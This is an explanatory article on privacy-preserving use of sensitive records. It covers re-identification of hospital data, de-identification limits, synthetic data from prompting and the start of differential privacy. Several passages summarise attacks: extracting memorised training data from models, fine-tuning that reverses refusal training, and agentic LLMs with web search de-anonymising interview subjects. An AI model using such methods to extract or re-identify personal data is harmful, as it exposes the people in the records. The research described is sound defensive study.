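# Differentially private fine-tuning of language models on sensitive records, and why prompting does not replace it

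## Why can patient records and service requests not simply be shared or trained on?

Differentially private fine-tuning trains a language model on confidential records so that the finished model reveals provably little about any one person in them. A language model is a program that learns to write by processing a great deal of text, and differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on one person's data. The obvious users are hospitals, public agencies and companies, which hold large collections of free text about patients, residents and customers that they usually cannot share because of the law or their own promises.

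Two invented records give an idea of the material. A hospital doctor might write the first and a tenant the second.

> *Discharge note*
>
> A 58-year-old retired ferry engineer came in on Sunday night with chest pain, two days after his brother's funeral. He had a blocked left anterior descending artery and received one stent. He lives alone above the bakery on the harbour. He quit his blood pressure tablets in March because of the cough. He drinks more than he told his GP. He is going home on aspirin and ticagrelor and will attend clinic in six weeks.

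> *Service request, category: heating.* No heat in 4C since Thursday. My son is on a ventilator at home and the space heater keeps tripping the breaker. Landlord stopped answering after I took him to housing court in May. Call after 3 pm, I work nights at the bus depot.

Neither record contains a name, and a neighbour would recognise both people at once.

People want such records in bulk for ordinary reasons. An epidemiologist with a hundred thousand discharge notes could count how many patients stopped taking a drug because of a cough, a detail that the coded fields of a hospital database often lack. Cities want to forecast demand for services. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017), a study of New York's 311 line for non-emergency requests, includes a model of request volumes meant to help the city allocate resources. Software teams need realistic records to test new systems. Companies that build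 assistants want real requests because contractors who talk to an assistant for a research dataset probably speak more carefully, and more like one another, than real users do, as Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in the survey *How to DP-fy Your Data*.

Hospitals sometimes need to share records urgently. *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (Nagesh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital where deaths from one condition rose unexpectedly. The hospital wanted a classifier, a model that sorts records into categories (here, patients at risk and not at risk), and consulted an outside organisation because it had no machine-learning expertise. Nobody at the hospital knew how to make the records private, so a year later it had shared no data and the surge in deaths remained unaddressed. The anecdote is plausible, though the paper doesn't name the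 hospital or say how many patients died.

Sharing is sometimes possible. New York City publishes its 311 requests, more than 3 million a year according to *Principles for Open Data Curation* (2025). The public table consists largely of coded fields such as complaint type, time and location, plus a free-form field for how the city resolved the request. Publishing this table is different from publishing the tenant's paragraph about the ventilator.

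### Models, fine-tuning and prompts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. The probability of a whole record $x$ of $T$ tokens is then a product:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. To train the model, the program takes existing text and computes the loss $-\log p_\theta(x)$, which is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. It then adjusts $\theta$ slightly to reduce the loss.

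Pretraining does this on a very large body of broad, mostly public text, and produces a foundation model that can be used for many tasks. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, more specific set, such as one hospital's discharge notes. Afterwards the weights carry traces of those notes, which make the model more useful to the hospital but also create the privacy risk.

Prompting gives a model text to continue without changing its weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request for a discharge note about a man with a blocked artery, so it exposes no records. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of examples, and if those are real notes, whoever runs the model receives them. The strongest models mostly run on another company's machines, and data use agreements and institutional policy often bar hospitals from sending notes there, according to *A local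 language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026). Even MIMIC, a widely used collection of de-identified hospital records, comes with limits on pasting it into prompts, as Nagesh and colleagues note.

Synthetic records are records that a model writes to stand in for real ones. They can come from a zero-shot prompt, a few-shot prompt or a fine-tuned model, so they may or may not have been made using real records.

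### Taking the names out

The traditional remedy is de-identification. Under the "Safe Harbor" rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital may share records after removing 18 categories of identifier, including names, dates and medical record numbers. But someone can still identify patients by linking the remaining data to outside information, and it is very hard to find every identifying detail in free text.

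The best-documented linkage comes from Washington State, which sold anyone a file of virtually all the state's 2011 hospital stays for $50. The file held 648,384 stays and no names or street addresses. *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* describes how Sweeney matched it to local newspaper stories about people in hospital, most of them after car crashes or assaults. Such stories tend to give a name, an age, a home town, a hospital and a date. Sweeney translated each incident into hospital diagnosis codes and looked for stays that fitted all the details. Only 5,232 stays carried a motor-vehicle code, so a hospital, an age and a postal code could narrow the candidates to one. Exactly one record fitted in 35 of 81 cases (43%), and an independent third party verified that all 35 matches were correct. Whoever makes such a match also sees the rest of the record, which may list drug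 dependency or a sexually transmitted disease as well as the injury.

Washington's file gave five-digit postal codes and ages in months, which is more detail than Safe Harbor permits, so the re-identifications there could be blamed on the state's release rather than on the method of de-identification. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the exercise in Maine and Vermont and found unique matches for 28.3% and 34% of the people named in newspapers. When they reduced the same files to the Safe Harbor standard, the rates fell to 3.2% in Maine (eight people) and 10.6% in Vermont (five people). The standard therefore lowered the risk without eliminating it. Sceptics such as the law professor Jane Yakowitz have argued that claims of re-identification are overstated, and people whose accidents make the newspaper are indeed easier to find than most patients. But a hospital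 cannot know in advance which of its patients somebody will have reason to look for.

Removing identifying details is harder in free text than in tables. A column headed "name" is easy to delete, but a name in a sentence has to be found first, and the software for finding it works less well when moved to another institution. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* cites a neural tool that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested redaction on 100 children's cancer notes from a Houston hospital, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifying passages. Stanford's purpose-built system caught 75.9% of them, though without the list of known patient details it normally uses. The best language model caught 96.0%.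 Of its 211 misses, 61 were local identifiers, such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of a building, which look harmless to an outsider.

The human annotators had missed some identifiers too. The models redacted 414 items that the annotators had left unmarked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them found that all 49 were genuine identifiers. Redacting more aggressively can also remove the drugs and diagnoses that make a note useful to researchers. One general-purpose tool in the same test produced 7,832 false alarms because it mistook drugs, diagnoses and body parts for names.

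Even if a tool found everything on the list, it would remove only "Sunday", "March" and perhaps the harbour from the ferry engineer's note. The occupation and the brother's funeral would remain, and since obituaries name surviving brothers, someone could use those details to identify the engineer.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this kind of information survives in *Paradox of De-identification*. They scrubbed 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital with a standard tool, then fine-tuned a small language model to predict what the scrubbing had removed or obscured: sex, borough, year and month of the note, neighbourhood income and type of insurance. The model identified sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For borough, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 58.57 from the diagnosis alone, 78.35 from the scrubbed note and 82.78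 from the original note. Scrubbing therefore lowered the score by less than five points. Identifiers that the tool missed may explain part of the score on scrubbed notes, but they can't explain the above-chance score from the diagnosis alone.

They then looked up the guessed attributes in a database of all the patients and picked one person at random from those who matched. At best this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate from always guessing the most common values. In a release as large as MIMIC-IV, the current version of that database, 0.34% is roughly 170 patients. The attack assumes a complete list of patients to search, which most outsiders would not have. But it uses only six coarse attributes of each patient, and a real attacker might well know more.

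Web search now automates much of the work that Sweeney did by hand. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic released 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary language models with search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the test to the whole set and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also built artificial interviews around real people, so that they knew the right answers. They then took a sample of the interviews in which the models could identify the person and masked the names. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. These people had public web pages and published work. A typical patient leaves less public information to search, but the tenant with the housing court case does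 leave some.

### Why a fine-tuned model leaks

A hospital that cannot share its patient notes might instead fine-tune a model on them and share only the model. However, the model can sometimes be made to write out a patient's address, even though nobody can read the address directly from the model's weights.

Language models tend to memorise rare strings because doing so lowers the training loss. Thousands of notes mention aspirin after a stent, so a model can learn to predict "aspirin" from a general pattern that isn't specific to any patient. A ten-digit phone number follows no such pattern. Even a model that has learned a lot about phone numbers in general can give each digit only about a one in ten chance, which makes a loss of $10 \ln 10 \approx 23$ for the whole number. The model can reduce that loss only by storing this particular number in its weights. *Characterizing Memorization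 in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which extractable memorisation rose consistently with the model's capacity and with how often a passage occurred in the data. A patient with forty notes that all open with the same address is therefore at greater risk of having that address memorised.

Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2021 that this was more than a theoretical worry. They sampled text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered passages of its training data word for word, including people's contact details. The usual test since then gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and counts a success if the model continues with exactly the other 50. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output some of its training data verbatim despite its safety training. According to *Extracting books from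 production language models* (2026), models memorise portions of their training data, but far from all of it.

Those models had learned from public text, so results on patient notes are more relevant here. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, fine-tuned on patient notes, reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information in 10,000 responses. The researchers checked each one by hand against the source notes. Such counts need careful interpretation, because a model can repeat a stock phrase that appears in half of a hospital's notes without harming anyone. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) therefore argues for separating shared boilerplate from text that reveals something about a particular patient. The 3,192 items were names, dates, places and similar details, so they are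 not boilerplate, though a date alone does far less damage than a name next to a diagnosis.

Training a model to refuse requests for private details leaves the memorized details in the model, and later training can make them extractable again. In the experiments of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a commercial model that had never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of 81 books produced long passages after fine-tuning on other literary texts. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports a similar effect for personal data: further training on harmless factual questions made email addresses from an old corporate archive easier to extract from three models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. The models' reasoning and refusals changed little, so the usual pre-release checks would have missed the problem. This evidence covers only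 one archive and one kind of personal detail, but a hospital that shares a model's weights cannot control what the recipient trains it on next.

### Why synthetic records leak too

Keeping the model secret and releasing only records it has generated does not by itself make those records private, even though each one describes a person who does not exist. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that such records are private a "common and dangerous misconception". A synthetic record is a sample from $p_\theta$, so if training has stored a real patient's details in $\theta$, those details are more likely to appear in the sample. For example, a synthetic record might change the ferry engineer's age but keep the same harbour, brother and stent.

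Many vendors of synthetic data test for this by measuring how close the synthetic records lie to the real ones. Typically, the vendor computes the distance from each synthetic record to its nearest training record, then does the same for a set of real records that the model never saw. The dataset passes if the synthetic records are no closer than the unseen ones on a summary figure such as the 5th percentile. A dataset can pass this test despite containing exact copies of training records, because a few dozen copies in a release of 100,000 barely move the 5th percentile. Those copies may well be of the most unusual people.

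Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, used such tests to attack generators of tabular data. They queried the generators, used only outputs that passed the tests, and reconstructed 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data. Most of the leakage came from the test scores, which vendors compute on the real records each time and show to their customers. Passing such tests therefore does not guarantee privacy, and five of the twelve vendors in their survey offered no stronger protection. Because the attack relied mostly on the scores, it does not show that outliers can be recovered from any synthetic dataset alone.

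### A model or a set of records

Training with a real privacy guarantee can produce either a model or a dataset, and the two suit different users. A hospital that wants help drafting its own discharge letters needs a model, and so does a company that wants its support assistant to understand how customers actually complain. Ponomareva and colleagues write that a model is usually easier to make well for a single known task, because a dataset has to serve many purposes, some of which nobody has thought of yet. The drawback is that developers cannot read the sensitive records to find out why the model fails, or hire people to label them.

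Synthetic records suit people who need to look at data or pass it on: university researchers, software testers, or the outside organisation in the story of the hospital deaths. If the records carry a proper privacy guarantee, these people can read, filter and label them, and train any number of ordinary models on them, without any further loss of privacy. The records also expose less than the model that generated them, because anyone with access to the model can ask it as many carefully chosen questions as they like, whereas a dataset is fixed text. The owner can lock the model away or erase it once the records exist. A common way to make private synthetic text is to fine-tune a model privately and then sample from it, so the choice is often whether to stop at the model or go on to generate records.

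Until about 2022, vendors mostly produced one synthetic dataset and discarded the model, according to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026). Many now let customers query the model itself and generate as many datasets as they want, which puts the original records at greater risk of exposure. Data protection law still largely judges anonymity one dataset at a time.

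Anyone who holds such records therefore faces two questions. The first is whether a capable general model that has never seen the records can invent discharge notes and heating complaints to use instead. If those are too unrealistic, the second is how to train on the real records and still promise the ferry engineer that his note will make almost no difference to what the trained model produces.

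## Can a model that has never seen the records write realistic ones?

A general model with no access to a hospital's files can write a convincing discharge note about a man with a blocked artery. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, found that 44 of 59 published studies made their synthetic data by prompting. But an epidemiologist needs a hundred thousand notes in which the share of patients who stopped a drug because of a cough matches the real records, and one convincing note doesn't show that the model can get that share right.

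### What it takes to match a distribution

The distribution of a hospital's records, $P(x)$, is the share of records with content $x$. Let $Q(x)$ be the same share among the records a model writes. Perfect fidelity would mean $Q(x) = P(x)$ for every $x$. Almost every free-text note is unique, so researchers can't check this directly and instead compare parts of the two distributions.

The easiest part to check is the marginals, which are the frequencies of one variable at a time, such as the share of patients over 80. Correct marginals do not guarantee a correct joint distribution, which gives the frequency of every combination of values. For example, if a hospital discharged 1,000 patients, of whom 300 live alone and 200 were back within a month, those totals don't determine how many of the patients living alone came back.

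| | Real: readmitted | Real: not readmitted | Synthetic: readmitted | Synthetic: not readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone (300) | 150 | 150 | 60 | 240 |
| Lives with others (700) | 50 | 650 | 140 | 560 |
| Total (1,000) | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 |

The synthetic data passes any check that looks at one column at a time. But in the real hospital, half of the patients who live alone return, compared with 7% of the others, while in the synthetic data the rate is 20% for both groups. A manager who used the synthetic data to decide whether nurses should visit people living alone would probably cancel the visits.

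A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $Q$ gives too little probability to things that really happen. Here it is zero for each variable separately and 0.11 for the pair.

Many different joint distributions have the same marginals. The number of patients who live alone and return could be anything from 0 to 200 without changing any total in the table. With 12 yes-or-no variables, the marginals fix 12 numbers, but specifying the joint distribution takes $2^{12} - 1 = 4095$.

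Rare cases are easy to lose because they hardly change any average. If a drug reaction affects one patient in 5,000, 100,000 faithful notes should contain about 20 examples. A generator that never writes one will still get the averages right, but a researcher looking for that reaction will find no cases.

Records also reflect the habits of the place that produced them, such as its abbreviations and the fields its staff leave empty. In the Japanese hospital database behind one of the studies below, 27% of otherwise eligible hip-fracture records had no body mass index (BMI). The researchers dropped every incomplete record, about half of the total, so the data their models had to imitate was tidier than the real database.

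### Prompts that contain nothing from the records

Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, asked GPT-4o for a table of 6,166 surgical patients with 13 variables. They compared it with VitalDB, an open database of operations at a hospital in Seoul. In the first phase, the prompt only described the variables in words. The table had no missing values and a correctly calculated BMI for every patient, but its population differed greatly from VitalDB's. Half of the patients had diabetes (10% in VitalDB) and half received a transfusion (5% in VitalDB). The average weight was 97 kg instead of 62 kg. The table put 1,174 people in the class for patients who will probably die without surgery, while VitalDB had none in that class. Two of the 13 variables matched: sex, which is usually split about evenly, and the case number, which counts from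 1 to 6,166.

Ages ran from 18 to 89 and averaged 53.5, and heights ran from 150 to 199 cm and averaged 174.5. Both averages fall in the middle of the range, as they would if a program had drawn each value evenly between two limits. The result therefore probably reflects how GPT-4o filled in the table more than what it had learned about surgery, since plenty of public text makes clear that most surgical patients don't have diabetes.

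*Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more careful procedure to get much more out of public knowledge. For a given disease, a language model turns medical reference text into a structured outline. Ordinary code then draws the patient's attributes, such as age, sex, income and habits, from published frequencies. The language model writes symptoms and test results to fit, and a checking step sends back sections that contradict one another. The system generated 60,000 records covering 98 diseases without starting from any real record. The frequencies of the attributes checked did not differ significantly from the published ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these records raised its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 61 to 85, compared with 83.5 after training on real data.

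Records built from public knowledge can therefore be as useful as real ones for teaching medical reasoning. This is weaker evidence that they match a real population. The attribute frequencies match because code sampled them from the published figures, so the language model contributed little to that match. Lai and colleagues warn that matching selected marginals does not make the records equivalent to a real clinical population, and that rare anomalies and complicated combinations of illnesses may be missing.

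The generated records are also unrealistically complete. Those from *Patient-Zero* scored 98 to 100 out of 100 for how many of the expected fields they filled in, while real notes from MIMIC-IV scored 45. Physicians asked to tell real records from generated ones judged 61% of the *Patient-Zero* records and 75% of the real ones to be human work. They tended to attribute complete, logical records to people and messy ones to machines, which is why they misjudged a quarter of the real records. An expert's judgment that a record looks real is therefore a poor guide to whether a collection of such records resembles a hospital's files.

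### Prompts that contain summary statistics

In the second phase of their study, Barr and colleagues gave GPT-4o the averages, spreads and ranges of VitalDB's numerical variables and the proportions of its categories. This time 12 of the 13 variables showed no statistically significant difference from the real data. This is the best-known result in favour of prompting. It shows that a model can turn summary statistics into a plausible table with no programming by the user, but 11 of the 12 matches are variables whose statistics were in the prompt, and the twelfth is again the case number.

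The one variable that failed was BMI, which GPT-4o had to compute from each patient's height and weight. Barr and colleagues did not test correlations, but their figures for BMI contain a clue. For weight $W$ and height $H$,

$$E\!\left[\frac{W}{H^2}\right] = E[W]\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{H^2}\right] + \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(W, \frac{1}{H^2}\right)$$

BMI is weight divided by height squared. Taller people tend to weigh more, so the covariance between weight and 1/height² is negative, which lowers the average BMI. A generator that draws height and weight independently loses this term, so its average comes out too high. GPT-4o's generated BMIs averaged 23.60, compared with 23.32 for the real ones. The spread is a stronger hint, because the published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5.2 for the generated BMIs and 3.6 for the real ones, and independent draws would give about 5.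 The generated table very likely had the right distributions of height and weight but paired the values at random.

Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) tested correlations directly, with much newer models, in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*. They drew 1,000 records of Japanese hip-fracture patients and computed the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of nine numerical variables, and the proportions of three categorical ones. In September 2026 they gave these figures to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and asked each model to write 1,000 patient records with clinically plausible relationships between the variables. The prompt did not include the real correlations.

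Gemini met the targets almost perfectly, Claude came close, and GPT missed several. The Barthel Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a person manages everyday activities, averaged 15.9 on admission in the real data and 4.9 in GPT's. Gemini's admission scores had the right mean and standard deviation, but their distribution had a different shape, with a median of 0 instead of 5.

All three did worse on what the prompt left out. The last row of the table below shows how well a regression trained on each dataset predicted the real patients' Barthel scores at discharge. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, and a negative value is worse than that.

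| | Real data | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation: amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Correlation: days to surgery and days to start of rehabilitation | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Correlation: Barthel score on admission and at discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Correlation: age and Barthel score at discharge | −0.38 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
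| $R^2$ when predicting real discharge scores | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.15 |

Averaged over all 36 pairs of numerical variables, the models' correlations were off by 0.09 to 0.11. Many of the real correlations are close to zero, so a table with no correlations would also get those about right. For the ten clinically relevant pairs that Momosaki and colleagues list, the real correlations average 0.27 in size, so such a table would be off by 0.27 on average. Claude's table was off by 0.27, GPT's by 0.13 and Gemini's by 0.11. GPT and Gemini therefore reproduced roughly half of the structure or a little more from general medical knowledge, while Claude reproduced essentially none on balance.

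Some of the errors look like exaggerated medical common sense. In Claude's data, more rehabilitation was associated with much better function at discharge, with a standardised regression coefficient of 0.49, compared with 0.007 in the real data. A regression tested within Claude's own data reached an $R^2$ of 0.63, so an analyst with no real records for comparison would have thought it worked well. Each model produced one table, through an ordinary chat interface, so the ranking of the three means little. Earlier results are more mixed. Momosaki and colleagues cite two studies in which prompted data broadly preserved relationships between pairs of variables, or at least some clinical correlations.

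Synthetic records seem to become much less realistic as the number of variables grows. Lin, Yu and Lee (2025), in *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, used OpenAI's o1 to imitate eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a classifier on the synthetic patients to predict death and tested it on real patients. They reported the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.82 with the five most predictive variables and 0.81 with ten, then fell to 0.69 with fifteen and 0.53 with twenty. With twenty variables, the model has to get 190 pairwise relationships right, compared with 10 for five variables.

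With ten variables and 10,000 synthetic patients instead of 1,000, the AUC reached 0.92, which is easily good enough for some purposes. With all 83 variables, however, none of four prompting strategies worked. The most elaborate strategy improved the distributions of single variables, cutting their average KL divergence from 0.58 to 0.30, but it did not improve the joint distribution, and the AUC slipped from 0.54 to 0.51. The study covers one prediction task and a model that is now old, so the exact point at which quality collapses has probably moved since.

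### Prompts that contain examples and rules

If statistics are not enough, the prompt can include some real records. In *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models for Generating Synthetic Operative Notes*, Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with surgeons' notes on three kinds of cleft lip and palate operation. They put a few real notes, anonymised by hand, into the prompt and had GPT-4o write 249 new ones, matching the number of real notes they had. The new notes shared little exact wording with the real ones but scored 0.86 to 0.88 against them on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts on a scale where 1 is identical.

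A senior surgeon who read 30 of the synthetic notes found them acceptable, though steps of the operation were sometimes slightly out of order. The surgeon also noticed that the notes imitated the dictation style of whoever wrote the examples, including the amount of anatomical detail. Other surgeons write far more tersely. BERTScore would not reveal this because it was averaged over every pairing of a real note with a synthetic one, so a hundred versions of one typical note could score as well as a hundred varied notes.

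The synthetic notes also did little to improve a classifier that Cox and colleagues trained to recognise the type of operation. Adding them to the full set of real notes made no meaningful difference. With only 5% of the real examples of each operation, the AUC for cleft lip rose from 0.915 to 0.929 when the synthetic notes were added, but results varied by 0.056 between random splits of the data, so the gain may be noise.

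The evidence on few-shot prompting for tables is weaker than the number of papers suggests. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026), which compares few-shot prompting with fine-tuning, points out that two well-known earlier methods added steps to plain prompting and mostly reported how useful the generated data was for training. One of them filtered the records after generation. Because of these added steps, the results do not show what the prompt alone achieved.

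*Adaptive refinement and prompt-guided conditioning for clinically realistic LLM-generated synthetic pediatric data* (Alomari, 2026) tests prompting near its limit. The real data were 9,220 records from a Chinese children's intensive-care unit, with ten variables, including whether the child stayed longer than three days. The prompt described long and short stays separately, giving ranges, averages, quantiles and category frequencies, then the strongest correlations and rules for variables that interact, such as age and admitting department. It also included a few example records. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 mini and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini each wrote 4,000 records per run.

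Alomari then removed records that were too common compared with the real data, and records whose length of stay differed from the prediction of a classifier trained on real patients. These filters and a check for duplicates discarded 41% to 49% of the output. The remaining records were about as useful for training as those from CTGAN and TVAE, two older generators that learn directly from the real table.

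The result is respectable, but it hardly shows that a model can do without the records. The statistics in the prompt and the filter that discarded nearly half of the answers both depended on real patients' data. Even the example records came from CTGAN, which had been trained on the real children's records. With this help, the language models roughly matched methods that are far simpler to run once someone has access to the data.

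Putting detailed statistics in a prompt also puts privacy at risk. A maximum, such as the highest glucose reading among the long-stay children or the greatest age in the hip-fracture sample, is one patient's value. One such number rarely identifies anybody, but a detailed prompt contains dozens. Momosaki and colleagues needed the data owner's approval to send even their summary statistics to the three AI companies, and the approval did not let them pass on the synthetic tables. Few-shot prompts can expose more. Alomari notes that Lin and colleagues put real patient records into a commercial model's prompt without considering the privacy implications.

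None of these studies limited what the prompt or the output could reveal about one patient. Alomari measured the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one, but a dataset containing exact copies can pass this kind of test. Private inference and Private Evolution also use prompting, but they add noise to guarantee such a limit.

### Why prompted records come out too alike

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, tends to continue text the way its training data did. Companies then tune it to follow instructions, usually by rewarding the answers that people prefer. In an idealised description of this step, the tuned model $\pi$ reweights the base model $\pi_0$ by the reward $r$:

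$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the base model. Suppose the base model writes tidy notes and rambling notes equally often, and raters slightly prefer the tidy ones, by 0.5 on the reward scale. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model writes $e^5 \approx 148$ tidy notes for every rambling one. This helps a person who wants one good note, but it badly distorts the proportions in a large collection.

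*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) measured how much tuning narrows a model's output by comparing the base and tuned versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Given three examples, each version wrote 500 posts for a collection of 20 internet newsgroups and chose the newsgroup for each post. The base model's posts covered 19 newsgroups and the tuned model's covered 14. For emails, the researchers turned each text into a vector and averaged the similarity between pairs. The average was 0.35 for the base model, 0.45 for the tuned model and 0.57 for GPT-4o, where a higher score means the emails are more alike.

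Prompts that ask for variety helped only somewhat. Giving GPT-4o a different persona for each email left the similarity at 0.58, while asking for many emails in a single response lowered it to 0.36, close to the base model's. For school maths problems, personas lowered the similarity, but mostly by changing surface details rather than the content of each problem.

Base models, however, follow instructions badly and make more mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also asked a strong model to pick the worst of four texts, one generated and three real, and it usually had more trouble spotting the tuned model's text than the base model's. Their explanation is that text close to the most common pattern looks real, while genuine but unusual text looks suspicious. The physicians who mistook messy hospital notes for machine output made the same error.

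Sampling settings can make rare cases even rarer. The temperature $T$ replaces each token's probability $p$ with a value proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so a temperature below 1 favours tokens that are already likely. Alomari found that low temperatures made the records repetitive and high ones made the models break the rules in the prompt, and settled on 0.2 for Claude. At that temperature, if a single token decides between two diagnoses with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the less common one appears about once in 59,000 draws.

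Rewriting real texts avoids much of this narrowing. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 100,000 short conversations from a prompt alone, and separately had it remove the abuse from 100,000 real exchanges on the forum 4chan. The conversations written from a prompt formed dense clusters, and pairs of them shared about three times as many two-word phrases as pairs of real exchanges did. The rewritten exchanges were as varied as the originals. The comparison is a little unfair, since the prompt didn't ask for conversations in the style of 4chan, but it fits the other findings. When private records are rewritten, however, each synthetic record is derived from one real person's record.

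Making generated text more varied does not necessarily make it more realistic. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, generated question-answering and story datasets at seven levels of diversity and used them to train models of 124 million to 8 billion parameters. More diversity helped, but models trained on real text did better on real test data than those trained on generated text of any diversity level. In the story task, the most diverse dataset was also the furthest from the real one, with a KL divergence of 3.0 compared with 2.5 for the least diverse. Similarly, prompting a model for more unusual patients may produce patients who don't resemble the unusual ones in the real records.

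### What a stronger model can fix

Some of these failures come from weak models or crude procedures and will become less common as both improve. A good model would probably no longer give half of all surgical patients diabetes, and a model that can write and run code can match any set of averages exactly. Code can also draw attributes from published frequencies, as in *Patient-Zero*, instead of leaving the proportions to the language model. Where the medical literature reports how two variables relate, a model that has learned more of that literature should reproduce the relationship more accurately. Stronger models than the three in the hip-fracture study were available by late 2026 and might well have scored higher.

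Other failures would remain even with a perfect model. Suppose a second hospital's real records look like the synthetic half of that table, perhaps because its nurses already visit everyone who lives alone. Both this hospital and the invented one have 300 patients living alone and 200 readmissions, so if they send the model only marginals, they send the same prompt. The model must then draw records for both from the same distribution $Q$.

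The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$, is the share of records that one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. Between the two hospitals it is 0.18. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathrm{TV}(Q, P_1) + \mathrm{TV}(Q, P_2) \ge \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_2) = 0.18$$

so for at least one hospital, at least 9% of the records are wrong. Intelligence doesn't help, because the prompt contains nothing that tells the hospitals apart. The only remedy is more information about the hospital, whether from the prompt or from public text that the model has already learned.

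Public text sometimes contains the information a model needs to write realistic records. A model that has learned from New York's published 311 table may have a fair idea of how many heating complaints arrive in January. But it has no way to learn what tenants write, how often they mention a ventilator, or that the boilers in one housing block failed last Thursday. It also can't learn a hospital's private abbreviations, its changing mix of patients, or the drug reaction that one of its doctors noticed this spring. People often want the records for these details.

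The gap hardly matters for other purposes. Momosaki and colleagues suggest using tables generated by prompting to write and test analysis code while a research team waits for access to the real data, and Lai and colleagues had medical students practise on simulated patients. A software tester who needs a thousand well-formed service requests can generate them with a zero-shot prompt without exposing anyone.

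A hospital that needs more realistic records could keep adding to the prompt, starting with correlations, then three-variable tables, then example records. Each addition improves fidelity by revealing more about the patients. A complete description of 12 yes-or-no variables is a table of 4,096 counts, and in a sample of 1,000 patients, many of the nonzero counts would describe exactly one person.

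## What does differential privacy promise, and what does epsilon measure?

To write realistic notes, a model has to learn something about a hospital's patients. Differential privacy limits how much the trained model can depend on any one patient. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the idea in 2006. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that turns records into a model, not of the finished model, so finding no real patients in a batch of synthetic notes does not confirm it.

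### The definition

Let $M$ be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as a training run with added noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be neighbouring datasets, which are identical except that one of them also contains one person's data. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

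If a person's data is included, the probability of any outcome is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times what it would have been without that data, plus a small allowance δ. The bound also holds with the two datasets swapped, so including the data can't make an outcome much less likely either.

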